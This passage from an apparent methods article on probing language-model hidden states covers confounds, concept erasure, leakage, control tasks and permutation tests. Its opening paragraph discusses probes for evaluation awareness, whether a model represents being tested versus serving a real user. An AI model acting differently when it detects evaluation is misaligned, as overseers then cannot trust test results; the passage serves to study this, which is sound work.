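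Confounds in the test prompts can also affect the results, even when the fitting prompts are carefully matched. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, fitted directions on 16 pairs of prompts that matched in style, length and topic and differed only in words that indicated an evaluation or a real user. At the best layer, the AUROC was above 0.7 in all six models. But the test compared benchmark questions with real requests that also differed in topic, style and length, as they acknowledge. They argue that the matched pairs make it unlikely that surface features dominate the direction. Yet if a word such as "evaluator" shifts the hidden state partly along directions that also respond to benchmark layouts, the fitted direction will be somewhat sensitive to layout, and the differences in the test prompts could account for part of the AUROC.

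### Controls that are part of the target

Some features correlate with a target because they help determine it. Removing such a feature is called over-control and can destroy the signal the researcher set out to measure. Negation is a standard example in sentiment analysis. Reviews that contain "not" may be negative more often than other reviews, which makes the word look like a confound, but the sentiment of a phrase like "not good" depends on it.

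*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) separates the two kinds of feature by how the correct label would change if the text changed. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the feature were replaced. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label. A film director's name has low values for both, since swapping "Spielberg" for another name does not change a review's sentiment. Negation has high necessity but low sufficiency, because its effect depends on the words around it.

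Erasing a feature needed to determine the target can leave a mixture of the two. Suppose reviews contain either "good" or "bad", 80% use "good", and some add "not", equally often with either adjective. Let T = 1 for positive sentiment and N = 1 for negation. Then 80% of reviews without "not" are positive, compared with 20% of those with it, so the slope of T on N is −0.6. If the hidden state has separate directions for T and N, marginal erasure of N leaves the score T + 0.6N, apart from scale and noise.

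| Review | T | N | Score after erasing N |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| bad | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| not good | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| not bad | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |

The average score is now 0.8 with or without "not", as erasure requires. With a cut-off of 0.5, every "not good" review now counts as positive, and these make up 80% of the reviews with negation. The resulting drop in accuracy would not show that the original probe had relied on a shortcut. Within-class erasure would keep the direction for T in this example, because the hidden state already contains the sentiment of the whole phrase. At an earlier layer, where the model may not yet have combined "not" with the adjective, erasing negation would remove information needed to determine the sentiment.

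Joshi and colleagues found that removing a necessary feature from a model's representations significantly hurt its performance. Performance with and without the feature still differed after they balanced the training data so that the feature no longer predicted the label. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) makes a related point about negation, which may be more frequent in some data sets than in others. A predictor that works only because negation is rare has not learned the task, so the unstable correlation is a reason to test negation carefully rather than delete it.

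Crossed designs are also harder to build for necessary features, because changing the label while keeping the feature fixed means changing something else. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Models tend to predict that it does when the sentences share most of their words. The language model RoBERTa-large scored 56.2% on one test set of high-overlap pairs where the correct answer was no, and 93.6% on another. The harder set included constructions, such as the passive voice, that were rare in the model's training examples, so the lower score reflected more than reliance on shared words.

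Whether benchmark format is a confound for evaluation awareness depends on how the researcher defines evaluation awareness. To a human reader, a question with four lettered options is reasonable evidence of a test, even if it came from a real user's request. The standard probe labels 94.5% of Devbunova's rewritten messages as tests. If the target is whether a prompt looks like a test, those labels may be mostly correct, and controlling for format removes part of the target. If the target is the prompt's actual purpose, those labels are errors, and some prompts may contain no evidence that would let any model work out that purpose.

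## Why a signal that survives a control may still come from the confound

Examples where the target and the nuisance disagree make it possible to separate the two, but an adjustment may still fail to separate them. A residual test assumes that the control removes everything the nuisance contributes to the result. If the control removes only part of that contribution, a probe that responds only to the nuisance can still pass the test.

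### Measurement error in the control

Researchers often have only a rough measurement of a nuisance. For example, they might control for a problem's difficulty using the share of attempts on which a model solved it, which depends partly on luck. The reliability of a control, λ, is the share of its variance that comes from the true nuisance, and the rest is random error.

Suppose that an outcome y equals the true nuisance, and that x has a correlation of r with the nuisance but no effect on y. All variables have variance 1. The researcher cannot see the true nuisance and controls for a measurement c with reliability λ. Random error weakens c's correlations by a factor of √λ, so

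r(x, y) = r, r(y, c) = √λ, r(x, c) = r√λ

Substituting these into the formula for a standardized partial coefficient gives

b = (r − r√λ·√λ) / (1 − λr²) = r(1 − λ) / (1 − λr²)

With r = 0.8 and λ = 0.7, x has a coefficient of 0.24 / 0.552, or 0.43, when the correct value is zero. The coefficient without any control is 0.8, so the control has removed a little less than half of the confounding. The table gives the false coefficient for other values.

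| Reliability of the control | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 | r = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| 0.7 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.87 |

The error is largest when x is strongly correlated with the nuisance, which is also when a control matters most. At r = 0.95, even a control with a reliability of 0.9 leaves more than half of x's original coefficient.

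Reliabilities of this size can easily arise in work on language models. If true solve rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a researcher estimates each one from k independent attempts, the variance of the true rates is 1/12 and the average error variance is 1/(6k), so the reliability is k/(k + 2). This is 0.71 for five attempts and 0.91 for 20.

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, use ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days, to illustrate the problem. Across 120 simulated days, the two had a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of the heat, which had a reliability of 0.4, left a significant partial correlation of 0.33. Controlling for the ratings failed to remove the false relation in 92% of 10,000 repetitions.

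They also calculated how often a test at the 5% level would find an effect of x when the nuisance explained the whole relation between x and the outcome. In the cases below, x and the control are equally reliable, and the second column gives the true nuisance's correlation with both x and the outcome.

| Sample size | Correlation | False positives, reliability 0.4 | False positives, reliability 0.8 |
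|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.6 | 12% | 7% |
| 300 | 0.4 | 19% | 9% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 48% | 16% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 76% | 25% |

More data makes this problem worse. The false coefficient stays the same size as the sample grows, but its standard error shrinks, so the test wrongly rejects zero more often. With 100 texts, the example coefficient of 0.43 has a standard error of about 0.06, so a false positive is almost certain. Probing studies commonly have thousands of examples, so a tiny p-value for a surviving coefficient does little to rule out a noisy control as the cause.

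If the researcher knows λ, dividing the control's two correlations by √λ recovers the true nuisance's correlations. In the example, these are 0.8 and 1, and x's coefficient becomes zero. The researcher can estimate λ by correlating two measurements of the nuisance that have independent errors. Westfall and Yarkoni favour structural equation models, which account for measurement error when fitted, but find that these models often need surprisingly large samples.

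An estimated confound direction is also a noisy control. If its cosine similarity with the true direction is κ, projecting it out leaves a component of the true direction with length √(1 − κ²). At a similarity of 0.95, 31% of the length remains. A newly trained probe can amplify that component if the hidden states have little noise along it.

### Curved relations

A perfectly measured control can still fail if the regression has the wrong shape. Suppose

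y = βx + g(c) + noise

where c is the only confounder and the noise averages zero for every combination of x and c. Let m(c) be the average of x at each value of c. Fit a straight line to each of the curves m and g across the data, and call the deviations from these lines m′ and g′. The partial coefficient of x, adjusting linearly for c, is

b = β + cov(m′, g′) / var(x̃)

where x̃ is again the residual of x on c. The second term arises because x̃ still averages m′(c) at each value of c. It is uncorrelated with the straight part of g but can be correlated with the curved part.

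The coefficient is therefore free of confounding if and only if the two deviations are uncorrelated. They are always uncorrelated if either curve is a straight line, so the researcher doesn't need to model both correctly, but a linear control can fail badly when both are curved.

For instance, let c be a text's length, normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and let x and y each equal c² plus independent noise with variance 1. Both are high for very short and very long texts, and x has no effect on y. Neither has a linear relation to length, so x has a coefficient of 0.67 whether or not the regression includes c. Adding c² reduces the coefficient to zero. The linear adjustment for layer number in Billa's steering study had the same weakness, because both quantities stayed low for most of the network and then rose.

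The fitted line also depends on which examples the researcher collected. Brannath and Scharpenberg (2014), in *Interpretation of Linear Regression Coefficients Under Mean Model Miss-Specifications*, use the curve y = 1 + x + x². If x is normally distributed with variance 1, the best straight line has a slope of 1 when the mean of x is 0, and −1 when the mean is −1. An adjustment for prompt length fitted on one benchmark may therefore be in the wrong direction on another, even if length is related to the hidden states in the same way in both.

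They propose a measure of association, the "mean impact", that allows for curved relationships. It is the largest change in the average outcome that a standardized change in the distribution of x could produce, and it equals the standard deviation, across values of x, of the average outcome at each value. The linear impact is never larger than this full impact. In the length example, the linear impact of c on x is zero but the full impact is 1.41. So a weak linear correlation between a control and the hidden states is no reason to think the control is harmless.

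A more flexible adjustment divides length into ranges and subtracts each range's average hidden state from the hidden states in that range. This removes differences in mean between ranges, however the hidden states vary with length. It needs enough examples in every range, and texts within a range can still differ in length.

### Interactions and "a xor b"

Several properties can also combine in ways that separate adjustments miss. Code two properties, a and b, as −1 or 1, and suppose they are balanced and independent. Their product ab is −1 when they differ and 1 when they match, so it records whether exactly one of them holds, the "exclusive or" of a and b (a xor b). Suppose

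h = au + bv + abw

where u, v and w are at right angles to one another. The product is uncorrelated with both a and b. Projecting out u removes every linear trace of a from the data as a whole but leaves abw untouched.

If a researcher now trains a probe for a on examples with b = 1, it will succeed, because ab equals a there. On examples with b = −1, it will rank every pair in the wrong order. Removing the direction for a causes this reversal if u is longer than w. Without the projection, a difference-in-means probe would have had weights u + w and, by the same algebra as in the ally and rival game, would have ranked the pairs with b = −1 correctly.

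Some methods for finding a truth direction present each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", then subtract from each hidden state the average for its answer word. Correctness, which these methods rely on, remains after the subtraction because it depends on the combination of the answer word and the true answer. Combinations of the answer word with an irrelevant property of the question, such as its topic, also remain, and removing all combinations of this kind would remove correctness too.

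Researchers have not settled how often language models represent these combinations linearly. If models represented each combination as strongly as its parts, |u| would equal |w|, and a probe trained only on examples with b = 1 would fall to chance when b = −1. Probes do not seem to fail this way in general, so the direction for ab, if it exists, is probably weaker than the one for a in most cases. It would still matter after a researcher erased the direction for a.

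LEACE has a related limit. He et al. show that if a yes-no nuisance shifts the hidden state in one direction when T = 0 and in a non-parallel direction when T = 1, LEACE's single projection cannot remove both shifts. TC-LEACE removes both by conditioning on T, but the shift could also depend on other properties. With m other yes-no properties, there can be up to 2ᵐ different shifts, and conditioning on T alone does not remove them all.

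In an ordinary regression where x and y both depend on the product ab, adjusting for a and b separately leaves x's coefficient unchanged. Adding ab as a third control removes the confounding.

### What a nonlinear probe can recover

Linear erasure gives the groups defined by a nuisance variable N the same average hidden state, but the groups can still differ in other ways. Suppose one coordinate is always 0 when N = 0 and is −1 or 1 equally often when N = 1. Both groups average 0, so a linear eraser has nothing to remove, yet the square of the coordinate equals N. If a researcher trains a small neural network on the erased hidden states to predict a target correlated with N, the network's success may come from N.

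Residualizing with each example's true label can make this problem worse. Suppose T and N are balanced and agree in 90% of examples, and one coordinate of the hidden state equals T. Regressing the coordinate on N gives a slope of 0.8, so the adjustment subtracts 0.4 when N = 1 and adds 0.4 when N = 0.

| T | N | Share of examples | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 45% | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 1 | 5% | 0 | −0.4 |
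| 1 | 0 | 5% | 1 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 45% | 1 | 0.6 |

After the adjustment, both N groups average 0.5 and a linear probe can do no better than guess. But the coordinate now takes four distinct values, one for each combination of T and N, so a nonlinear probe can predict N from it with 100% accuracy, up from 90% before the adjustment.

As EleutherAI explains, the output of ordinary LEACE is a fixed function of the hidden state alone, so it cannot contain more information about N than the hidden state does. EleutherAI suspects that the label-based method is most useful for editing the activations of a frozen model, which, unlike a newly trained nonlinear probe, cannot adapt to the traces the method leaves.

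Several erasers also aim to remove nonlinear information. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train an encoder that turns a hidden state into a new vector and a decoder that rebuilds the hidden state from that vector and the nuisance label. A penalty discourages any statistical dependence between the vector and the nuisance. Because the decoder gets the label separately, the vector needs to keep only the information that the label doesn't provide.

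On BERT's representations of short biographies, classifiers trained on the new vectors predicted gender with about 56% accuracy, close to chance, and profession with about 74%. At similar gender accuracy, an earlier nonlinear method, Obliviator, reached 56% for profession, or 61% in a version that used the profession labels. The erasure was less thorough on LLaMA-3.2-1B, where gender accuracy was around 63% and profession accuracy about 81%.

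The method's theoretical guarantee assumes that training reaches perfect reconstruction and perfect independence, and that all other content of the hidden state is independent of the nuisance. Simai and colleagues call the second assumption idealized and report that small departures from it did little damage in a simulation. The biography data departs from it considerably, since most of the surgeons are men and most of the nurses are women.

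Better training cannot remove this difficulty, because the conflict between marginal and within-class erasure also holds for nonlinear methods, as He and colleagues prove. A representation that distinguishes surgeons from nurses but is fully independent of gender overall must still reveal gender within at least one of the two professions.

*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) predicts the nuisance class of each representation, then applies a transformation specific to that class, reshaping all the classes towards the same bell-shaped distribution. If the prediction is wrong, the representation gets the wrong transformation. After the method was applied, nonlinear probes for the nuisance were only as accurate as always guessing the largest class. The method also lowered profession accuracy on the biographies from 80.0% to 70.2%, and accuracy on a task with tweets, where the nuisance was race, from 75.8%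 to 71.0%.

However, the fairness results suggest that the probes missed some information about gender. If the erased representations were independent of gender, a classifier that used only them would choose each profession equally often for men and women. In Saillenfest's results, a measure of the difference between these rates fell only from 0.572 to 0.391. A nonlinear probe at chance is stronger evidence of erasure than a linear one, but another classifier may still be able to predict the nuisance variable.

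### Leakage from the adjustment procedure

Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) warn in *Confound-leakage* that removing confounds can itself leak information in machine learning. The table with four distinct values shows one way this can happen. The adjustment changes each example by an amount that depends on its confound, and a flexible model can learn to detect that amount.

*Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* describes a likely case. The researchers predicted two scores on a cognitive test and expected the predictions to get worse after they removed the effects of sex, age and education, but the predictions improved slightly. They attribute the improvement to leakage, which, according to Hamdan and colleagues, is most likely when the confounds are strongly correlated with the target and the model has many features. Both conditions held in the cognitive test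 data, and both are common in probing, where a hidden state has thousands of coordinates.

An improvement alone doesn't prove leakage, though, because removing a nuisance can also improve prediction by cancelling variation unrelated to the target, as in the suppression example. To distinguish the two explanations, a researcher can shuffle the hidden states among the examples while leaving the controls in place, apply the same adjustment, and retrain the probe. The shuffled hidden states contain no signal about the target, so any reliable success on new examples must come from the controls.

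A separate problem arises when the researcher estimates the adjustment on all the data before splitting it into folds for cross-validation. Cross-validation trains a probe on all but one fold and tests it on the remaining one, repeating this for each fold. Residuals from a regression on the whole data set have exactly zero covariance with the control across all the examples. If the covariance happens to be slightly positive in the training examples, it must therefore be negative in the test examples.

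The effect is easiest to see when the target and control labels are identical. After the adjustment, the residuals within each class sum to zero. If the researcher holds out one example whose residual is +1, the residuals of the other examples in its class must sum to −1, so their average is negative. A probe trained on them will tend to put the held-out example in the wrong class, and accuracy can fall below chance. The researcher might conclude that the signal is absent or even reversed, when the procedure caused the low accuracy.

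Neuroscientists met these problems earlier, because they train similar classifiers on brain recordings. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, examine the ambiguity about what drives decoding performance when the decoded variable is confounded. *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control* describes an adjustment inside each fold, which works as follows:

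1. Standardize the controls using only the training examples.
2. Regress each feature on the controls, again using only the training examples.
3. Subtract the predictions of this regression from both the training and test features.
4. Train the classifier on the adjusted training features and evaluate it on the adjusted test features.

*Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice* compares the two procedures on real data by predicting people's sex from brain activity while controlling for brain size and age. Regression on the whole data set and regression within folds both removed linear confounding effects, but the within-fold version gave estimates closer to performance on new data. Normalizing the features before or after the adjustment made no difference.

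Regression within folds does not prevent the kind of leakage in the four-value table. Step 3 still changes each test example according to its own control, so a nonlinear probe can learn the pattern in training and use it in testing. Adjusting the whole data set at once also tends to bias results in the opposite direction from confound leakage, because it can hide a signal, while leakage can create one.

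*How to remove or control confounds in predictive models* leaves the features unchanged and selects a test set in which the target and confound are almost uncorrelated. In a group of 608 people, fluid intelligence and age had a correlation of −0.67. This fell to −0.17 when selected participants were removed until half remained, and to −0.07 in the final test set, which had a fifth of the participants. A model that predicted intelligence only through age should perform close to chance on such a set. But a good result would not show that the model ignores age, for the same reason that uncorrelated test data could not distinguish the two scores in the restaurant example.

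### Erasers fitted on correlated data

Methods that erase a confound by projecting out a probe's weights rest on the assumption that those weights capture the confound. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this assumption is unsafe. They prove that a trained probe is likely to use other features too, even when the confound's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy.

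For example, suppose T and N are each either −1 or 1 and agree in 90% of cases. The hidden state has two coordinates, t and n. The first, t, equals T. The second, n, equals N when T and N agree and 3N when they disagree.

| T | N | t | n | n + t | n − t | 3t − 2n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | −9 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −3 | −2 | −4 | 9 |

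A probe for N could classify every example correctly using n alone, with the closest examples at a distance of 1 from the decision boundary. A probe that uses n + t also classifies every example correctly, but its closest examples are at a distance of 2/√2, or about 1.41. Training methods that favour a wide margin, including logistic regression run for long enough without a penalty, will therefore converge on n + t, which gives the target as much weight as the nuisance even though n alone is enough.

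Projecting out this probe's weights leaves n − t. This value is 0 for the 90% of examples on which T and N agree, which erases their information about T. N is still perfectly readable on the other 10%. A second round of projection would leave nothing.

LEACE avoids part of this failure. It needs only one projection to remove the difference in means, which does not depend on how widely a particular classifier separates the closest examples. Here the only score left, apart from scale, is 3t − 2n. This score averages zero for both values of N and still separates the two values of T perfectly. But among examples with T = 1, it is 1 when N = 1 and 9 when N = −1, so it is another mixture of target and nuisance, like T − 0.8N in the earlier example.

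The mixture also makes the erasure specific to the data used to fit it. If the researcher applies the same projection to a new data set in which T and N are unrelated, the remaining score averages −4 when N = 1 and 4 when N = −1. A new probe could predict N from this score with an AUROC of 0.75. This dependence on the data may help explain why the four procedures in *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice* gave mixed results when the data set and its confounds changed.

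Checking whether a probe can still predict N does not settle the matter. On the fitting data, LEACE guarantees that a linear probe will fail. On new examples, some researchers compare the probe with what T alone reveals about N. He and colleagues calculate that the best AUROC from T alone is

½ + |β|/2

where β is the difference in the share of T = 1 between the two N groups. For the chest X-rays, with β about 0.77, this gives 0.885.

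If a probe exceeds this value, the representation must contain information about N beyond what T implies. It may also contain such information when the probe scores lower, because erasure can spoil the probe's comparisons between T classes while leaving N readable within them. With the X-rays, a classifier given only the embeddings after LEACE predicted chest tubes less well than the diagnosis alone would, yet classifiers could still detect tubes among patients with the same diagnosis. It is safer to predict N separately within each class of T and report every result, because an average can hide a class in which N is easy to predict.

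## Baselines and null distributions for residual tests

A probe may still reach an AUROC of 0.60 after a researcher adjusts the hidden states for a nuisance variable. Chance for a single score is 0.5, but that is often the wrong baseline for a whole analysis. The probe may have memorised labels, the control may predict the target equally well without the hidden states, or the researcher may have tried 36 layers and reported the best one. Ruling out each explanation requires a different comparison.

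### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how easily a probe can memorise. They used part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe assigns each word in a sentence to one of 45 categories, such as adjective or plural noun. For the control task, they assigned each distinct word a random category and kept it wherever the word appeared, so "run" might count as an adjective in every sentence. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and remembering its category. Control-task selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

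The table gives results for ELMo, an early language model, and for an untrained network that processes ELMo's word vectors with random weights.

| Hidden states | Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | Linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
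| Untrained network | Linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The nonlinear probe gained only 0.1 points on the real task, but it could memorize nearly all the random labels. The linear results also make hidden states harder to compare. The linear probe is slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, and barely more accurate than on an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer and the untrained network rely more on recognizing individual words, which is harder to do from the second layer.

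Each word has to keep the same random label wherever it occurs. If every occurrence drew a new label, no probe could beat guessing on new sentences, so the task would not measure memorisation. *Excess Separability* requires a run on such fully random labels to check for leaks, because any better-than-chance accuracy on held-out examples must come from a fault in the procedure.

Control tasks have drawn two main criticisms. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table is the best solution to a control task, because each word always has the same label. In real text, a word's label can vary ("love" can be a noun or a verb), so the two tasks differ in more than the randomness of the labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested the assumption that control accuracy reflects only the probe. Accuracy on the random labels fell substantially when the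 hidden states came from a model with random weights, so control accuracy also depends on the representation. In *Understanding Language Models Through Discovery and By Design*, Hewitt (2024) called the control-task baseline "a bit of a kludge".

Random labels have a more basic limitation as a baseline for residual tests, because they are unrelated to both the target and the nuisance. A probe for occupation that detected only gender would do far better on real occupations than on random labels, so it would be highly selective but still confounded.

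Researchers can reduce this problem by building the control task around the confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that distinguish successful from failed hidden states taken from different positions. Success rates varied by position, so a probe could do well just by inferring the position. One control gave every state at a position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate. The probes' AUROC exceeded that of the second control by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, and the difference was positive for all 50 probes, so position alone does not explain their success.

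### Conditional probing

If a control c already predicts the target, researchers often train one probe on the hidden state and another on the control, then subtract:

performance(h) − performance(c)

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed giving the control to both probes instead:

performance(c and h) − performance(c)

The two can differ sharply. Suppose the target is T = c + z, where c and z are uncorrelated, and c accounts for 80% of the variance in T and z for 20%. If performance is measured by R², the results depend as follows on what the hidden state contains.

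| Hidden state contains | Separate probes | Conditional probing |
|---|---|---|
| c only | 0 | 0 |
| c and z | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| z only | −0.6 | 0.2 |

In the last row, the hidden state contains exactly the part of the target that the control misses, yet a probe on the hidden state alone scores far below a probe on the control alone. Similarly, hidden states predicted correctness on obscure questions less well than prompt features did, but adding them to the prompt features could still have improved the prediction.

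With R² as the measure, conditional probing gives the share of variance that the hidden state explains beyond the control, so any variance that both explain counts toward the control.

Hewitt and colleagues measure performance as the reduction, in bits, of a probe's uncertainty about the label. They call this usable information because it depends on what a chosen kind of probe can extract. An encrypted document, for example, still contains an address, but a person can't read it. Their control was the model's input layer, which represents each word without its context. With separate probes, ELMo's first layer had 0.20 bits more part-of-speech information than the input layer, and the second had 0.16 bits more. Conditioning on the input layer instead gave 0.22 and 0.20 bits, halving the gap between the two layers. In RoBERTa, the apparent loss of part-of-speech information in later layers was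 limited to information already available from the input layer. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning did not change the pattern across layers.

A positive result does not prove that the hidden state contains information beyond the control. In the earlier example of text length c and its square, suppose the target and the only informative coordinate of the hidden state both equal c². A linear probe then explains none of the target's variance from c alone, and all of it once the hidden state is added. The hidden state only encodes length in a form that a linear probe can use. Hewitt and colleagues count this transformation as a real contribution by the model, but a researcher trying to rule out length should also include c² in the baseline.

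Noise in the control can also produce a positive result, and a control identical to the target label always produces a difference of zero.

### Repeating the whole analysis

Neither kind of difference indicates how large a result could arise by chance. To find out, a researcher can shuffle the target labels among the examples, repeat the analysis and record the score. Many repetitions produce a null distribution, the range of scores to expect when the labels have nothing to do with the hidden states. If m of B shuffles score at least as high as the real labels, the p-value is

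p = (m + 1) / (B + 1)

With 57 shuffles, p can't be lower than 1/58, or about 0.017.

The spread of the null distribution matters as well as its mean. Noël ran one control with random labels and another with random directions, and their scores differed more in spread than in mean. The same gap between a real score and a control's mean can therefore be unusual for one control and ordinary for the other, so Noël divided each gap by that control's spread.

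*Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) distinguishes two permutation tests by whether the classifier is retrained after each shuffle. The first keeps the trained classifier fixed and shuffles only the test labels, which shows whether that classifier beats chance. The second shuffles all the labels and trains a new classifier each time. It shows whether any classifier can learn to beat chance, which is what a claim about decodability requires.

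Alve (2026), in *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, extends this reasoning to every step that uses the labels. Under the null hypothesis, the real labels are one of many equally likely arrangements. If the same procedure produces every score, the score for the real labels is equally likely to have any rank. This is no longer guaranteed if the researcher tunes the analysis on the real labels and reuses those settings for the shuffled ones.

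Alve simulated 25 data sets from wearable sensors with no real effect and eight candidate methods to choose from. At a nominal 5% level, the permutation test rejected the true null in 6 data sets (24%) when the chosen method stayed fixed across shuffles, and in 1 (4%) when each shuffle repeated the choice. With only 25 data sets, the exact size of the gap is uncertain. For a probe, the choices to repeat include the layer, the token position and the penalty on large weights. The division into folds can also matter. When Alve balanced the folds using the real labels and kept them for the shuffled ones, the average null AUROC on one data set was 0.471. Rebuilding the folds for each shuffle brought it close to 0.5.

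A control that uses the target labels must also be refit after each shuffle. Task-conditional LEACE, for example, uses them to estimate what to erase. A regression of hidden states on prompt length doesn't use them, so its coefficients stay the same unless the shuffle changes which examples are used for training.

The researcher must also shuffle labels across independent units. In Alve's simulations, each participant contributed 8 to 30 similar recordings, and tests rejected true nulls 70–80% of the time when they treated the recordings as independent. Tokens from one document or paraphrases of one question create the same problem, so each such group should keep a common label when the researcher shuffles.

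### Shuffling within groups

Shuffling labels across a whole data set breaks their connection with the nuisance variable as well as with the hidden states, so it is a poor test of whether a signal remains after controlling for that variable.

Suppose T and N are balanced and agree in 90% of examples, and the hidden state contains only N. A probe for T reaches 90% accuracy by reading N. If we shuffle T across all examples, it becomes unrelated to N, so probes trained on the shuffled labels score about 50% and the original result looks highly significant. If we instead shuffle T separately within the N = 0 and N = 1 groups, each group keeps its share of positive labels. Probes trained on these labels also reach about 90%, so the original result no longer looks significant.

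*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls this a local permutation test. The test is valid if every arrangement of the labels within a group is equally likely under the null hypothesis. The control that shuffled labels within positions works the same way. By contrast, Billa's shuffles within prompt families did not hold depth fixed.

Few examples share exactly the same value of a continuous control such as length. In *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders*, Berrett, Wang and colleagues (2018) shuffle one variable so that arrangements consistent with its relation to the control are more likely. The researcher has to estimate that relation, and Berrett and colleagues prove a limit on the extra false positives that errors in the estimate can cause.

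Local shuffling also handles perfect aliasing better than residualizing does. In the reasoning study by Sahoo and colleagues, every question from a given benchmark had the same reasoning label, so shuffling labels within benchmarks would have changed nothing. Every shuffled score would equal the real one, and p would be 1 even though the probe's accuracy was 100%. This result would show that the data cannot separate reasoning labels from benchmark labels, whereas residual accuracy at chance looks like evidence about the model.

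### Simulating data with no effect

Researchers can measure how often a residual test fails by running it on data for which they know the answer. *Excess Separability*, an August 2026 preprint by Florian Braun, does this for a test of benchmark contamination. A benchmark is contaminated if its questions were in a model's training data, which can inflate the model's score. Braun trains a probe to distinguish the hidden states of suspect questions from those of reference questions that were probably not in the model's training data. Membership in the training data is the target, and any other difference between the two sets of questions is a nuisance.

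Braun measures the nuisance by training a second classifier on features that the model under test did not compute, including the average word vector, short character sequences, length, punctuation and probabilities from an independent language model. Excess separability is the probe's balanced accuracy minus this baseline's. It is not conditional probing, because it compares two separate classifiers.

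Braun simulated hidden states for 200 suspect and 400 reference items in a 12-layer model. In one simulator, the hidden states were normally distributed and independent across layers, while in the other, signals and noise accumulated from layer to layer and extreme values were more common, as in real language models. The suspect and reference items differed on the surface, but neither set was contaminated. The table gives false-positive rates in the simpler simulator at a nominal 5% level.

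| Features in the baseline | Baseline accuracy | Best layer minus baseline | Contrast between layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.652 | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| 400 | 0.609 | 0.530 | 0.000 |
| 1,200 | 0.570 | 0.988 | 0.025 |

Adding features made the baseline worse, because a fixed number of items gives a less accurate estimate of the useful direction in a larger space. This gave the probe a spurious advantage. A full permutation test could not correct this, because shuffling the membership labels also removes the surface difference. The probe and baseline accuracies then both fall to about 0.5, and their difference falls to about zero, however poor the baseline is.

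Braun solved this by comparing layers with each other, using weights that sum to zero. If accuracy is 0.66 in early layers and 0.70 in later ones, the contrast is 0.04 whether the baseline is 0.65 or 0.57. This also changes the hypothesis, because the test now detects whether separability grows with depth, not how far the probe exceeds the baseline.

The contrast has its own weakness because surface differences may not be equally easy to decode at every depth. When they became 50% easier to decode with depth in the simulated network, the false positive rate rose from 0.017 to 0.717. In the more realistic simulator, accuracy on uncontaminated items fell from 0.754 at the first layer to 0.657 at the last. This made the contrast negative even without contamination, and the test could not detect contamination.

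To correct for this, Braun uses a placebo, a comparison in which the effect cannot exist. He splits the reference items into two groups that differ on some surface feature, such as length, about as much as the suspect and reference sets differ. Neither group was in the training data, so any change in the probe's accuracy with depth must come from surface differences. The final statistic is

Σ w × (accuracy on the real comparison − accuracy on the placebo)

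where the sum runs over layers and w is each layer's weight. With this correction, false positives at 50% growth fell from 0.717 to 0.050. The placebo has to be as large as the real comparison, since probe accuracy depends on sample size. A half-sized placebo produced false positives at a rate of 0.217 in the simpler simulator, compared with 0.067 for a full-sized one.

The simulations also showed why the null distribution needs refitted probes. A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the existing items. Braun's version kept the trained probe fixed, which left out the variation from training on a limited sample. It rejected true nulls at rates of up to 0.087, while permutation with refitting held the rate between 0.020 and 0.025. Refitting was fast because a ridge probe's predictions are a fixed matrix multiplied by the labels. After computing the matrix once, Braun could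 run 2,000 shuffles in 2.4 seconds, compared with a projected 1.9 hours for training every probe from scratch.

### Planting an effect

A low false-positive rate does not show that a test can detect a real signal, so Braun also added a membership signal to the simulated hidden states and measured the test's power, the share of data sets in which it detects the signal. Power reached about 0.8 when accuracy was one to two percentage points higher at the best layer than at the first. A negative result from this test is therefore weak evidence against smaller effects.

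Power also depends on the feature that defines the placebo groups. When that feature was only loosely related to the real surface difference, power fell from 0.825 to 0.450. The false positive rate stayed at or below 0.050, so checking it alone would not have revealed the loss of power.

### Returning to real models

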